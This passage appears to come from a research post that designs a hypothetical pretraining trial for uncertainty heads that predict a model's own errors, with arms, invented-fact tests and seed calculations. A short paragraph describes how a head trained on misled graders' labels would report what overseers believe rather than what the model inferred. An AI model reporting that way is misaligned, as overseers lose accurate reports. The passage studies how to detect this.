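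Random grading mistakes do much less damage. If the 30 mistakes could fall on any answer, no head can predict them, and the best head estimates 3% for right answers and 97% for wrong ones, which still separates them perfectly. Mistakes are dangerous when they follow a pattern the backbone can represent, such as those from a grading model that has learned a common misconception.

The true answer to a question can differ from the answer people accept, even though people write the questions and the answer keys. The difference is clear when someone has misled those people. For example, if an intruder enters a building and deletes the security footage, a guard who checks the footage will say that nobody entered. A head trained on the guard's answers would learn to give the same answer, even if the model had inferred what happened.

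A test of an uncertainty head can't reveal this fault if the test labels and training labels come from the same source, as when Prasad and colleagues used Gemini for both. The test needs labels from a different source. One option is to test on invented facts, because the experimenter then knows every correct answer without asking a grader.

### An illustrative trial

The hypothetical trial below shows how these checks could test the whole proposal. Nobody has run it, and its numbers are assumptions unless they come from a study named here.

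Each run pretrains a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that takes 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations, or about a week on one data-centre GPU. There are five versions of the run, called arms:

| Arm | What happens to the uncertainty head | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No head | None during pretraining | Shows what an ordinary model already represents |
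| Stop-gradient | Trains throughout without changing the backbone | Shows when errors become detectable |
| Joint | Trains throughout and changes the backbone | Tests the proposal |
| Shuffled | Same as joint, but each label comes from a random other token in the batch | Shows whether any extra loss would have the same effect |
| Late | Same as joint, but only for the last 4 billion tokens | Shows whether an early start matters |

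The head predicts whether the model's top token is wrong, and it receives labels only for names and numbers. The late arm has labels for 5% of its tokens and the other arms with a head have labels for 1%, so each head gets 200 million labels. If the label counts differed, the joint arm might do better only because its head had seen more examples.

The experimenter also invents 24,000 facts, such as "The regional court of Velmar sits in Tarsin", each with one of 50 invented towns as its answer. The experimenter randomly assigns the facts to six equal groups, and each fact appears in the corpus 0, 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 times, depending on its group, in varied wording. Another 4,000 facts each appear 256 times with an answer that is false according to the experimenter's key. At 15 tokens per sentence, these sentences make up about 0.5% of the corpus. The head gets no labels for them.

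Because the groups are random, the wording of a question can't reveal whether the model has learned the answer. A question-only predictor should have an AUROC of 0.5, and a higher score would mean the test has a leak. The experimenter also reassigns the facts to groups for each seed, the number that sets a run's random choices. All five arms with the same seed share one corpus, but a fact that they have read 1,024 times may be missing from the corpus for another seed. Probes on models with other seeds can therefore serve as the swapped-model control without further pretraining.

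After pretraining, all the models get the same post-training, first on example answers and then with the RLCR reward for accurate confidence. Post-training includes none of the invented facts, and no arm keeps the uncertainty loss. A model this small should be able to learn to name a town and state a percentage, though it won't become a capable assistant.

#### What to measure

The main measure is the AUROC of a probe that predicts errors on invented facts. The experimenter fits the same kind of probe to every arm, since one arm has no head, using half of the 24,000 facts and testing on the other half, which ask about different relations. The other measures are:

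- the next-token loss on new text, to detect harm to the language model
- the AUROC of the model's own output probability, and of the probe among answers given with at least 90% probability
- the share of questions that one arm answers correctly and another doesn't, to detect a change in the pattern of errors
- the change in the estimate after further training that teaches or merely mentions some of the facts in the group that never appeared
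- the AUROC and calibration error of stated confidence after post-training.

The false facts provide one more check. No probe should separate them from true facts that appeared equally often, because the model learned both in the same way.

#### How many runs

The main measure varies by chance with the choice of test questions and with the seed. With 6,000 right and 6,000 wrong answers and an AUROC of about 0.75, the standard error from the choice of questions is 0.0044. No study considered here gives a figure for how much runs of the same arm differ between seeds, so we assume a standard deviation of 0.01.

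For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two arms at the usual 5% significance level, the number of seeds per arm is roughly

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (seed deviation² + question error²) / d²

Given Ashuach and colleagues' factual gaps of 0.015 to 0.034, 0.02 seems a reasonable difference to look for. The formula gives 15.7 × (0.01² + 0.0044²) / 0.02² = 4.7 runs. The experimenter also has to estimate the variation from these few runs, which raises the requirement to 6. The table gives the corrected number of runs for other assumptions.

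| Difference in AUROC to detect | Seeds per arm if the seed deviation is 0.01 | Seeds per arm if it is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.01 | 20 | 67 |

Running six seeds in each of five arms takes 30 runs and 3.6 × 10²¹ operations, or about a week on 30 GPUs. Adding test questions would reduce the variation in the results only slightly, because most of it comes from the seeds. The experimenter should therefore begin with a few runs of the no-head arm to measure how much results vary between seeds and check that the model learns some but not all of the invented facts.

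#### Which results would support the proposal

The proposal depends on a chain of four claims, and each has its own comparison.

| Claim | Result that would support it | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's internal signals contain information about its errors | In the no-head arm, the probe beats the output probability and probes on models with other seeds | The probe does no better than the output probability |
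| The head's gradient improves that information | The joint arm's probe beats those of the no-head, stop-gradient and shuffled arms by about 0.02 or more, with almost no rise in next-token loss | The joint arm matches the stop-gradient arm, or the shuffled arm improves just as much |
| The improvement survives post-training | The joint arm's lead over the stop-gradient arm is about the same after post-training | The lead disappears |
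| The model's words draw on it | Stated confidence has a higher AUROC in the joint arm than in the stop-gradient arm, and changes when the model learns a new fact | The joint arm's probe is better but its stated confidence isn't |

If the joint arm outperforms the late arm, that would support adding the head early. If they perform equally well, a developer could add the head to an existing base model through continued pretraining instead of paying for a new run.

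Some results would be harder to interpret. If the joint arm's probe improves but the model also gets different questions wrong, its errors may only have become more predictable. If the probe improves but its estimates fall equally for facts the model learns and names it merely sees, the gradient has strengthened a familiarity signal. If the stop-gradient arm catches up with the joint arm after post-training, RLCR alone would have been enough.

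The shuffled arm is also a weak control for the effect of adding an informative loss. Its labels contain no information, so its head soon learns to output the average error rate and then sends little gradient to the backbone. An informative loss unrelated to self-monitoring, such as predicting which questions most models get wrong, might improve the probe as much as the real labels do. A sixth arm could test this by training the head jointly with the backbone, using the errors of a model with another seed as labels. This would apply the swapped-model control to pretraining and add six runs.
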